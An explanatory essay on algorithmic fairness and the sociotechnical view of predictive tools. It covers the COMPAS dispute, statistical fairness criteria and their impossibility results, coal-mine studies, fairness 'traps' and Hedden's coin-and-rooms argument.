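# Algorithms as Causes and Remedies of Social Injustice: The Sociotechnical View

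## Background: predictions about people and the statistics of fairness

Courts, banks, employers and hospitals use predictive algorithms to help decide which defendants are jailed before trial and who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical care. Critics hold that these algorithms deepen existing social injustice, while supporters hope they will reduce it by replacing officials' guesswork and prejudice with something more consistent. On the sociotechnical view, examining an algorithm alone cannot settle the matter, because its effects depend on the institution that uses it, the staff who read its output, the data it uses and the surrounding society. Another approach is to judge fairness from the statistics of a model's predictions. Psychologists proposed criteria of this kind for educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Computer scientists returned to them in the 2010s, most intensely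 after a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending.

### How a prediction becomes a decision

A predictive model starts from records of past cases. Each record pairs facts about a person, called features (age, earlier arrests, income, blood pressure), with what happened to that person afterwards, called the target variable (a new arrest within two years, say, or a missed loan payment). A training procedure then searches for a rule that predicts the target from the features with as little error as possible across the past cases. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares the ideal result to a lookup table that gives, for every combination of features, the share of people with that combination who had the outcome. No real data set has enough people to fill every cell, so the procedure has to generalise from similar cases. For a new person, the model returns a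 score, such as 0.3. If the model is good, three in ten people with the same recorded features had the outcome, but the score doesn't show which ones.

A score leads to a decision only once someone chooses a cut-off and attaches a consequence to it. The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a lender loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, a ratio that *Classification* uses for illustration, it should lend only when the chance of repayment exceeds six in seven. That means refusing anyone whose risk of default is above about 14 percent. In criminal justice, too, the worse mistake may be to let a bad risk through. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and upwards of 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone harmless. Taken literally, a ratio of 2.6 would justify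 flagging anyone with a risk above 28 percent, and a ratio of 15 anyone above about 6 percent. The model cannot supply these ratios, so someone has to decide how bad it is to detain a person who would have done nothing.

The consequences of a high risk score vary just as much. At a bail hearing, it may lead to higher bail or jail. A bank may reject the applicant without anyone reading the file. But a probation office or a clinic may use the scores to give the most help to the people with the worst predictions, and a mistaken flag there leads to little more than an unneeded appointment.

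Sometimes no fixed rule links a score to a decision, and one person decides how much weight the score gets. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the newsroom's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, describes the case of a Wisconsin man who stole a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw a high COMPAS score for violent reoffending, rejected the agreement and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, the tool's designer testified that he had not built it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, which he thought he would probably have given without the score.

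The target variable is suspect because it is whatever somebody happened to record. A court wants to know about future crime, but its data contain arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending did reoffend. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, comparisons of accuracy between the groups may be misleading, and the data alone are not enough to determine by how much.

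Deleting race or sex from the features does not remove its influence on the predictions, because other features together carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call this problem redundant encoding in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For instance, a browsing history contains many clues to a person's sex, each weak on its own.

### Fairness as comparison and justice as what is due

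"Unfair" can mean two things in complaints about algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates them with a distinction that the philosopher Joel Feinberg drew in 1974. For Feinberg, justice consists in giving people their due. Justice is non-comparative when what a person is due can be determined by considering that person alone. A court that convicts an innocent woman wrongs her, however it treats everyone else. Justice is comparative when what a person is due depends on what others get. An employer may owe no one a bonus, yet an employee has a grievance if a colleague who did the same work receives one and she does not.

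Some writers reserve "fairness" for the comparative notion and "justice" for the non-comparative one. American constitutional law makes a roughly similar division between equal protection and due process. The usage is not settled, but the distinction is useful because there can be grounds for one kind of complaint without the other. If a court wrongly jails a third of the innocent people in every racial group, each person wrongly jailed has a non-comparative complaint, though no group has a comparative one.

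### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, sold it to courts and prisons across the United States. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The questions do not cover race but do cover whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS produces a set of scores from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

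ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind the investigation. Reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores from Broward County, Florida, and kept only those from before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. The central comparison covered 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. The reporters took a medium or high score to mean that a person was at risk of reoffending, and they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

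Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 percent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have had low scores (48 percent, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants). In a separate regression that held prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending constant, ProPublica found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

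Northpointe answered that ProPublica had measured the wrong thing. A judge who reads a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and flagged defendants of both races had new arrests at similar rates, 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. The company attributed the difference in errors to the groups' different distributions of scores. It considered the error rates useless to practitioners, who cannot know in advance which defendants will stay out of trouble. ProPublica agreed that a group with more arrests should be expected to have more flags, but called this only part of the story. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

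The two sides were dividing by different totals, which are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the tool flags. ProPublica's reply to Northpointe describes its 45 percent as a share of "higher risk" Black defendants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise defines the false positive rate as a share of those with a positive prediction. Both wordings instead describe the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome. On the Broward counts, 37 percent of flagged Black defendants and 41 percent of flagged white defendants had no new arrest, so the mistake reverses ProPublica's finding.

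The finding has held up fairly well against more technical objections. Some critics thought the cut-off was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16 and 5 percent, a wider gap in relative terms. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified an error in how the reporters built their data set, which included too many reoffenders and so put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. Correcting the error changes the share of flags that are right, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. Each of these is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not, so it does not depend much on the proportion of reoffenders in the data.

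### Four statistical criteria

Each side in the COMPAS dispute relied on a statistical fairness criterion, which is a condition on a model's predictions or errors. Usually the condition is that some rate be equal across social groups. Four such criteria recur in the literature. In the formulas below, $A$ is a person's group, $S$ is the score, $\hat Y = 1$ means the person is flagged (the positive prediction), and $Y = 1$ means the outcome occurs.

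| Criterion | Condition for any two groups $a$ and $b$ | Broward County, Black and white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b)$ | Flagged: 59% and 35% |
| Equalized odds | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | False positive rate: 45% and 23%. True positive rate: 72% and 52% |
| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=b)$ | Flags that were right: 63% and 59% |
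| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b) = s$ for every score $s$ | Similar reoffending rates at each score from 1 to 10 |

Demographic parity means that each group receives the positive prediction at the same rate. It suits settings where a law or policy calls for proportional shares, such as some hiring and admissions. Hardt and colleagues object to it as a general standard because a firm can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. The careless choices may then leave the second group with a poor track record. Their second objection is that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome.

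Equalized odds means that false positive rates and true positive rates are the same in each group. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, so it equals one minus the false negative rate. COMPAS failed this standard. Hardt and colleagues proposed it partly for its incentives. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, and an institution that predicts badly for a minority has to bear the consequences itself instead of passing them on. Hardt and colleagues also showed how to impose it on a finished model by using different cut-offs for different groups and, where necessary, some randomness. An obvious objection is that two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group.

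Predictive parity means that a flag is right equally often in each group. Calibration requires the outcome to be equally common across groups at every score, and also requires the score to match the observed frequency. Of the people in any group who score 0.3, for example, 30 percent should have the outcome. Chouldechova uses "calibration" for the equality between groups alone, which is all one can check in COMPAS, because a score of 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70 percent chance. The argument for calibration is that without it a score is weaker evidence about one group than about another, and a judge who knew this would have reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration is the only statistical criterion of this kind necessary for fairness. But ordinary training tends to produce calibration as long as the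 features reveal group membership, so a vendor who reports good calibration may have done nothing specifically to make the system fair.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a court flags everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.9, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in two groups. If the first group has 100 people at each score, the prediction will be correct for 75 percent of the people flagged. If the second has 150 people at 0.6 and 50 at 0.9, it will be correct for 67.5 percent.

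The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment can support different fairness standards, depending on what makes two people alike. It supports equalized odds if people are alike when they go on to behave in the same way, and predictive parity or calibration if they are alike when they carry the same risk.

### Why the criteria conflict

One might hope for a better tool that meets all the standards together. Consider two groups of 1,000 defendants each.

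| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| Flags | 500 | 250 |
| Right flags | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders with a flag | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 100/750 = 13.3% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

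Chouldechova showed that this follows from an identity which holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right, and FNR and FPR the false negative and false positive rates. In a group of $N$ people, $Np$ reoffend, and the tool flags $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For every right flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the $N(1-p)$ people who do not reoffend gives

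$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

For group A this is $1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.40$, and for group B it is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.133$, with only the first factor differing. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

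An institution can shift the inequality from one measure to another, but each shift has a drawback. If the court lowered group A's false positive rate to 13.3 percent while keeping 60 percent of its flags correct, it could identify only 100 of A's 500 reoffenders instead of 300. Or it could give up predictive parity and raise group B's false positive rate to 40 percent by cancelling some of B's flags at random and adding others. The tool would then satisfy equalized odds exactly, but it would wrongly flag 300 people in group B instead of 100, without making anyone in group A better off. This would remove group A's comparative complaint about error rates but give 200 more people in group B a non-comparative complaint about being wrongly flagged.

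The conflict disappears in two cases. If the base rates are equal, the first factor in the identity is the same for both groups. If prediction is perfect, there are no errors to distribute. With predictive parity, prediction does not have to be perfect, because a tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in both groups. Such a tool may still miss many reoffenders, but it can miss the same share in each group.

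Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores rather than flags. They showed that calibration is compatible with two balance conditions only if the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. The balance conditions require that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and that people who do not have it also get the same average score in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $p$. If people with the outcome have average score $x$ and the rest have average score $y$, then $p = px + (1-p)y$, so $p(1-x) = (1-p)y$. If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, then $p$ must be the same too, unless $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which is perfect prediction.

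Settling for near-equality does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, restate the incompatibility and study what relaxed versions of the criteria still permit. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk scores, so experienced judges who estimated risks by hand would face the same conflict. A critic who faults an algorithm for failing one of these criteria therefore needs to ask how the people it replaced would have done on the same test.

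It is harder to say how much the conflict matters for justice. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) attributes it to a narrow method that examines a single decision point and ignores the social inequalities before it and the harms after it. Even if that view is too quick, two imaginary courts that both produce the table for groups A and B illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a flag means thirty days in jail before trial, so people who would not have reoffended lose on average twelve days in group A and four in group B. In the second, a flag brings a caseworker and the bus fare to the next hearing. Group A's higher rate might reflect heavier policing of its neighbourhoods in the first court, and a real difference in offending caused by structural injustice in the second. Every criterion that applies to a flag gives the same result for both courts, because these criteria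 depend only on the counts of group, flag and recorded outcome. What can anyone conclude from such numbers about whether either court treats people justly?

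## What it means to call an algorithm a sociotechnical process

Telling the two imaginary courts apart requires describing more than the model, and the usual word for what must be described is "sociotechnical." The results of a sociotechnical process depend on how its technical and social parts act on each other, so neither part alone explains them. Strictly speaking, an algorithm is only one part of such a process. The whole is the algorithmic decision system, which consists of a predictive model or rule and the people, procedures and institution that turn its output into decisions. The word comes from research on British coal mines, where output was not keeping up with the new machinery.

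### From coal mines to computer systems

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on group relations, began studying work in the newly nationalised coal industry. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that productivity lagged behind mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 percent and miners were leaving for factory jobs. Small, self-managing groups of miners had once handled the entire cycle of work at the coal face. Under the mechanised "longwall" method, far more men worked together, each with a single task, and supervisors coordinated them. Trist and Bamforth (1951) described the effects on the men in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*. Bamforth, a former miner, had also found a seam at his old colliery in South Yorkshire where the men had brought back self-managing groups at a higher level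 of mechanisation, with high output and few accidents. The regional coal board stopped the research there and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper, because it thought other miners would expect the same.

A later study in Durham came closer to a controlled test by comparing coal faces with similar conditions, equipment and personnel but different work organisation. Where groups of 40 to 50 men rotated jobs and shifts among themselves, output was 25 percent higher, costs were lower, and accidents, sickness and absence fell by half. These figures come from a researcher who championed the method, though according to Trist the National Coal Board did not dispute them. The groups had also worked out their own pay system, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of cohesion and pay. But if the equipment was the same, it cannot explain the difference in output. Technology could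 also undo the social arrangements. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that the miners' group autonomy survived several attacks by management and ended only with full automation, which included surveillance of the work.

The Tavistock researchers sought the best match between equipment and work organisation, which they judged by economic performance and job satisfaction, not by justice. One of them, Trist, followed his colleague Emery in reserving the term "sociotechnical" for organisations whose output depends directly on material means. "Regulative" organisations, which maintain norms or the position of interest groups, may use technology, but only as an adjunct. By this definition, a mine is sociotechnical but a court mostly is not, although an office in the court that produces risk scores might be.

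Researchers in science and technology studies, which examines how people make and use knowledge and machines, later asked how social groups shape the technology itself. In 1984 the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker argued that different groups at first have different ideas of what a new device is for. This period ends when the relevant groups regard their problem as solved, whether or not the resulting design is the best one.

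Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum took a similar view of computers in 1996, when they divided bias in computer systems into three kinds. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when a model learns from the arrest records of a police force that patrols some neighbourhoods more than others. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. If a screen has room for only ten applicants and lists them alphabetically, people called Young may get fewer interviews. Emergent bias arises in use, as it might when a court sentences people using a score designed for another purpose, so a program can become biased without anyone changing its code. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies these categories to machine learning. It observes that statistical methods have handled pre-existing bias reasonably well, but argues that researchers also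 need to consider the other two kinds. Concern about bias in the 1990s also fed into value sensitive design, a method for building chosen values into technology. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes how designers using this method go back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical work.

### Five errors of abstraction

Programmers routinely treat a component as a black box, specifying its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that research on fair machine learning has taken this habit too far. They name five "traps" that result and draw a remedy for each from science and technology studies. Their argument is conceptual and supported by illustrations, so it shows how things can go wrong but not how often they do.

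The framing trap is a failure to model the entire system over which fairness is supposed to hold. A pretrial risk tool predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, but a judge decides on release, bail or detention, which is the outcome that matters to the defendant. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 40 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. The judges follow it for the first group but release half of the flagged defendants in the second. The tool satisfies demographic parity, but the court detains 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. Selbst and colleagues want designers to model at least one social element, such as the judges' responses, along with the technical ones, and to state which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers.

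The portability trap is moving an algorithm from the setting it was designed for to one where it misleads or does harm. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity, and the equipment failed. Fairness methods also rest on assumptions. Some treat the recorded data as close to the truth, while others treat the groups as basically alike and differences in the data as distortions. The first assumption may suit a bank's repayment records better than a police force's arrest records. The remedy is to document an algorithm's intended uses and limits and to check its assumptions again in each new setting, even when one court borrows it from another. This matters more for algorithms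 than for generators, because an algorithm in the wrong court will keep producing scores and nobody may notice that it doesn't fit.

The formalism trap is to suppose that mathematics can capture the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and is open to political dispute. Under American employment guidelines, for example, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women pass a fitness test, the women's rate is 67 percent of the men's. This does not settle the legal question, because the employer may answer that the test is job-related and a business necessity, and the applicants may then show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. A program that enforces the 80 percent ratio leaves out these arguments. Without rejecting formal definitions,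 Selbst and colleagues recommend keeping the definition open until the groups concerned have had a say, and giving defence lawyers a formal chance to dispute a risk score before the judge.

New technology can also change the behaviour and values of the people around it, and overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. The sociologist Steve Barley watched two otherwise identical hospitals introduce CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians, who were already struggling over power, began to fight over who could manage the scanner and interpret its results. In sentencing, Selbst and colleagues worry that a score for dangerousness will draw attention to keeping people locked up, which is one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment, and away from rehabilitation, which has no score. Unlike the hospital case, which Barley observed, this shift is a possibility that someone would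 need to check. The proposed remedy of pilot studies and "what if" scenarios would help with that. In one scenario, a county adopts a tool to reduce its jail population and the next government uses it to keep people in jail.

Finally, the solutionism trap is a failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release most defendants charged with nonviolent crimes, without using any predictions. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest that designers go through the traps in reverse order, first asking whether to build anything and comparing the proposed tool with existing human decisions and other policies. Where a law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's did for sentencing, designers move on to the remaining questions. Selbst and colleagues also advise strong resistance to new technology when a situation is too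 complex to model. That advice is less cautious than it sounds, because rejecting the tool leaves the judges' existing practice in place, and that practice may be just as hard to model.

### What researchers take for granted

Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for hidden assumptions across the research literature. They collected articles published from 2017 to 2020 in four major computer science conferences and in highly ranked outlets across many disciplines. Their abstract gives the total as 310, but the counts in their appendix add up to 280. They classed 210 of these as technical, 70 as social, and none as fully sociotechnical. Claims that went beyond any one field of application appeared in 203 articles, which suggests that a preference for methods usable across fields is common.

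| Literature | Assumption | What writers take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Engineering | Every problem has a technical solution |
| Technical | Equivalence | Different notions of fairness are interchangeable |
| Technical | Translation | Moral and legal ideas can become mathematics without loss |
| Technical | Distributiveness | Every fairness problem concerns how something is distributed |
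| Technical | Explicitness | Designers can list the relevant biases and groups in advance |
| Technical | Independence | A method that works on one data set, on past data or in isolation will also work elsewhere, later and in combination |
| Social | Black box | Technical methods are all much the same |
| Social | Bad actor | The blame lies with the technology alone, or with people alone |
| Social | Purity | Human judgement, or else the algorithm, is the unbiased standard |

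The distributiveness assumption is easy to miss. When face recognition does not work for some people of colour, Dolata and colleagues see an injury to their dignity, but a technical study is likely to treat it as an uneven distribution of correctly recognised faces. The independence assumption can fail because fair components may add up to an unfair system. For example, a firm might interview only people who pass two tests, each of which passes half the men and half the women. If the same men pass both tests but women's results on the two are unrelated, half the men and only a quarter of the women get interviews, even if no one at the firm misuses anything.

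The review gives stronger evidence that these assumptions exist than that they are widespread, because it quotes examples but does not count the articles that make each assumption. Its finding that no article was sociotechnical also depends on a demanding definition, which required an article to treat social and technical components as equally important, dependent on each other and adjusted together. The review classified several self-described sociotechnical articles as social because they dealt with society at large.

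Dolata and colleagues propose evaluating the outcomes of the whole decision process, including the people, the technology, the information that passes between them and the wider environment. Otherwise, measures that each look sensible to the people who chose them may conflict. For example, lawmakers may forbid an organisation to collect data on race or sex in order to prevent discrimination, while most technical methods for reducing discrimination need those data. Dolata and colleagues also doubt that having a human sign off on the algorithm's decisions is much of a safeguard, because the algorithm can direct that person's attention to some facts and away from others, and employees may end up justifying its output instead of checking it.

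In one passage they go further and claim that nobody can work out how the whole system will behave from the structure of its parts or from what happens inside them. Read literally, this would be awkward for their own proposal, since even a complete description of the people and the software might not allow anyone to predict the result. They more plausibly mean that studying the components separately is not enough. That weaker claim is enough to support their practical conclusion that making the model fairer does not guarantee a fairer system.

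### Three claims in one word

People who call an algorithm sociotechnical may be making a descriptive, an explanatory or a normative claim.

The descriptive claim is that people and technology interact. This is true of almost any tool, including a thermometer, so it is not very informative.

The explanatory claim is that no one can predict outcomes from the model alone. Unlike the descriptive claim, it could be false in a particular case. One way to test it is to keep the technology fixed, change the setting and see whether the outcome changes, roughly as the Durham comparison did. A bank that automatically refuses everyone below a cut-off is almost a counterexample, because anyone who knows the model, the cut-off and the applicants' files can predict who will be refused. They can't predict from these how a refusal will affect an applicant, which may depend on whether other banks use the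 same score.

The normative claim is that moral assessment must cover the whole system. Selbst and colleagues commit themselves to this claim when they write that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, and that applying these terms to a tool apart from its social context is a category error.

The descriptive claim does not entail the normative one. Consider a statute that bars women from owning land. Its effects depend on registrars, judges and families, and it may have no effect in a district where officials ignore it. So the descriptive claim is true of the statute, and so is the explanatory claim, because we can't predict what will happen from its text alone. A reader needs to know something about the society to understand the statute, but can still judge it unjust without investigating the institutions that apply it.

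Getting from the explanatory claim to the normative one takes a further premise, for instance that only outcomes matter morally. Selbst and colleagues cannot easily use that premise, because their case against formalism relies on fairness being partly procedural. They could argue instead that a procedure is something an institution carries out, so a model by itself has none. But that is a claim about what fairness is, and the fact that people and machines interact does not establish it. Dolata and colleagues' argument has the same gap. They call algorithmic fairness a sociotechnical phenomenon because developing algorithms is a social practice, algorithms affect people's lives and the public argues about them. All of this is also true of bridges, yet an engineer can judge whether a bridge is sound without evaluating the transport ministry. These objections do not refute the normative claim,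 but they show that it needs a separate argument.

### Where the system ends

One objection to the normative claim is that the system may be too large to evaluate. A judge's decisions depend on bail law, which depends on legislators, who depend on voters, while defendants' records depend on policing, housing and schools. If the system includes all of this, an evaluator could never finish describing it and would have nothing outside it for comparison, and anyone responsible for a bad result could blame another part. Selbst and colleagues accept that including the entire network would destroy the benefits of abstraction. But their minimum of one technical and one social element is a weak constraint, since a vendor could meet it by modelling the clerk who types in the data.

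The boundary of the system being evaluated depends on the question, and whoever draws it has to defend it. If a county asks whether a vendor has delivered the accuracy it promised, the model and some test data may be enough. If the question is whether the county detains people fairly before trial, the boundary has to include the judges, the bail rules and perhaps the buses that take defendants to court. A comparison of two bail procedures in the same county could leave out schools, even though schools affect who gets arrested, as long as they affect both procedures alike. An evaluator can leave something out only if including it could not change the answer. In the framing trap example, the rates of recommended detention were equal, but including the judges revealed a two-to-one difference in actual detention, so an evaluator could not defend leaving them out.

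The coal studies show what can happen when the boundary is wrong. In the East Midlands, a new system of continuous mining was worked by self-managing groups of 20 to 25 miners, who had unusually high productivity and job satisfaction. According to Trist, the research ended when a new chairman took over and the project came to look like a trial of its coal-cutting machine, which seemed less promising than a rival. Researchers made the opposite kind of mistake at an American mine in the 1970s. They set up self-managing groups in one section, with good results, but did not foresee how miners elsewhere would react. Some inexperienced recruits won places in a second such section, which gave them the top rate of pay. The resentment this caused split the union, and the method did not spread to the rest of the mine.

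Even with this reply, people can still choose a question that suits them. A vendor will prefer to talk about accuracy, and a defendant's lawyer about detention. Each can defend the boundary they draw for their own question, so they also have to argue about which question the county should ask.

Even with an agreed boundary, the people inside it have to keep each other informed. In *Algorithmic fairness as sociotechnical system*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2025), researchers at the Dutch justice ministry, divide the life of a system into three stages: defining fairness, designing the system and operating it. Each stage has a technical and a social side, and seven flows of information connect them. For a court's risk tool, the first two flows would run between lawyers or philosophers, who explain which norms apply, and developers, who explain which statistical criteria can be met together.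 In the third, both sides use what they have learned to revise their concepts. The fourth gives designers guidance on trade-offs, including non-statistical measures such as recourse (telling people what they could change to get a different result) and contestability (letting them challenge the process itself). Once the tool is in operation, judges learn through the fifth flow what a score means and how certain it is. In the sixth, staff record unforeseen behaviour, and in the seventh they use those records to revise the original definitions.

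The scheme could serve as a checklist for finding conversations an agency has skipped. Bargh and colleagues derived it from published research and did not test it in an agency. They also misdefine the base rate when explaining Chouldechova's result, an error in the second flow, which is supposed to carry technical results to everyone else. They define it as a social group's percentage of the data set, but it is the percentage of the group that has the outcome. A court that relied on their definition might collect equal numbers of records from each group and expect the fairness criteria to stop conflicting. But groups A and B in the earlier example had 1,000 defendants each, and their false positive rates still differed by a factor of three.

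## Whether fairness belongs to the model, the decision or the whole system

The claim that moral assessment must cover the whole system requires a separate argument, which usually starts from how scores affect people.

1. Fairness concerns how institutions treat people and what people receive.
2. What a score does to people depends on the decision attached to it, the staff who read it and the institution they work for.
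3. So one model can contribute to fair treatment in one place and unfair treatment in another.
4. Therefore fairness is not a property of the model alone.

A study of Kentucky by Megan Stevenson supports the second premise. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites her finding that introducing risk assessment at bail hearings benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Stevenson traced the difference to judges rather than to the tool, so an audit of the scores alone would have missed it. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas, but within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

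We can test the third premise by returning to the two imaginary courts. The tool makes the same mistakes in both, but one court jails the people the tool flags, while the other helps them.

| Mistake | Group A | Group B | If a flag means detention | If a flag means help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would not have reoffended | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 750 (13.3%) | Jailed for nothing | Helped without needing it |
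| Not flagged, will reoffend | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | Released, then reoffends | Misses help that might have prevented a crime |

When a flag means detention, the people with the most serious complaint are in the first row, and they are three times as common among the harmless members of group A as among those of the other group. When a flag means help, the people with the most serious complaint are in the second row, where the groups are equal, and the gap in the first row becomes a small advantage for group A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Mayson (2019) and the philosopher David Gray Grant both draw this contrast: extra false positives among Black inmates seem unfair to them if the result is incarceration, but not if it is a useful service. Even a flag meant as help may be a burden if the caseworker reports missed appointments to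 the judge.

The third premise looks secure, but whether the conclusion follows depends on how it is read. On the modest reading, someone who knows everything about a model still doesn't know whether its use is fair, and the table is enough to show that. On the strong reading, a model is not the kind of thing that can be fair or unfair, and this doesn't follow from the premise. A tape measure that reads two centimetres short is inaccurate even in a drawer, although nobody can tell from the tape whether any customer got a bad suit. Defenders of standards for the model think fairness is like accuracy in this respect.

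### People, coins and rooms

The best-known defence is Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden separates predictions from decisions and accepts that officials may use a perfectly fair algorithm for nefarious ends. He asks whether the algorithm itself is unfair to individuals because of their group membership. He also gives a reason to doubt the first premise, at least if it covers only actions. In 1995 the African American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers think her belief that he was staff was already objectionable, regardless of how she acted on it. If beliefs can wrong people, perhaps predictions can too.

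Hedden tests which statistical criteria fairness requires by finding a clearly fair algorithm and checking which criteria it violates. In his example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person then goes into one of two rooms, also at random. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A happens to contain 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails.

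| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that were right | 75% | 60% |
| All predictions that were wrong | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden collects from the literature, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems don't explain these violations. The results differ between the rooms because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while all of those in room B have close to even odds. Yet nobody has a complaint about how the algorithm treated their room. It ignores rooms and uses the one relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary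 for fairness, though a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong.

He admits that rooms differ from races. Nobody has a history of being oppressed for being in room A, and rooms do not influence how coins land. But a single counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute a claim that fairness always requires some condition, so the argument works logically.

The eleventh criterion, calibration, is met, but it cannot fail in this setting because the scores are the true chances. Meeting it doesn't show whether it matters, so Hedden also relies on the usual argument about evidence and adds that a miscalibrated score seems to treat people differently because of their group. He endorses calibration cautiously, saying that no criterion is necessary "except perhaps" this one. Calibration can also require an algorithm to use group membership. If the coins have no labels, but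 everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance, a calibrated algorithm has to take the room into account. Forced to choose, Hedden would give up the idea that a fair algorithm ignores group membership rather than give up calibration.

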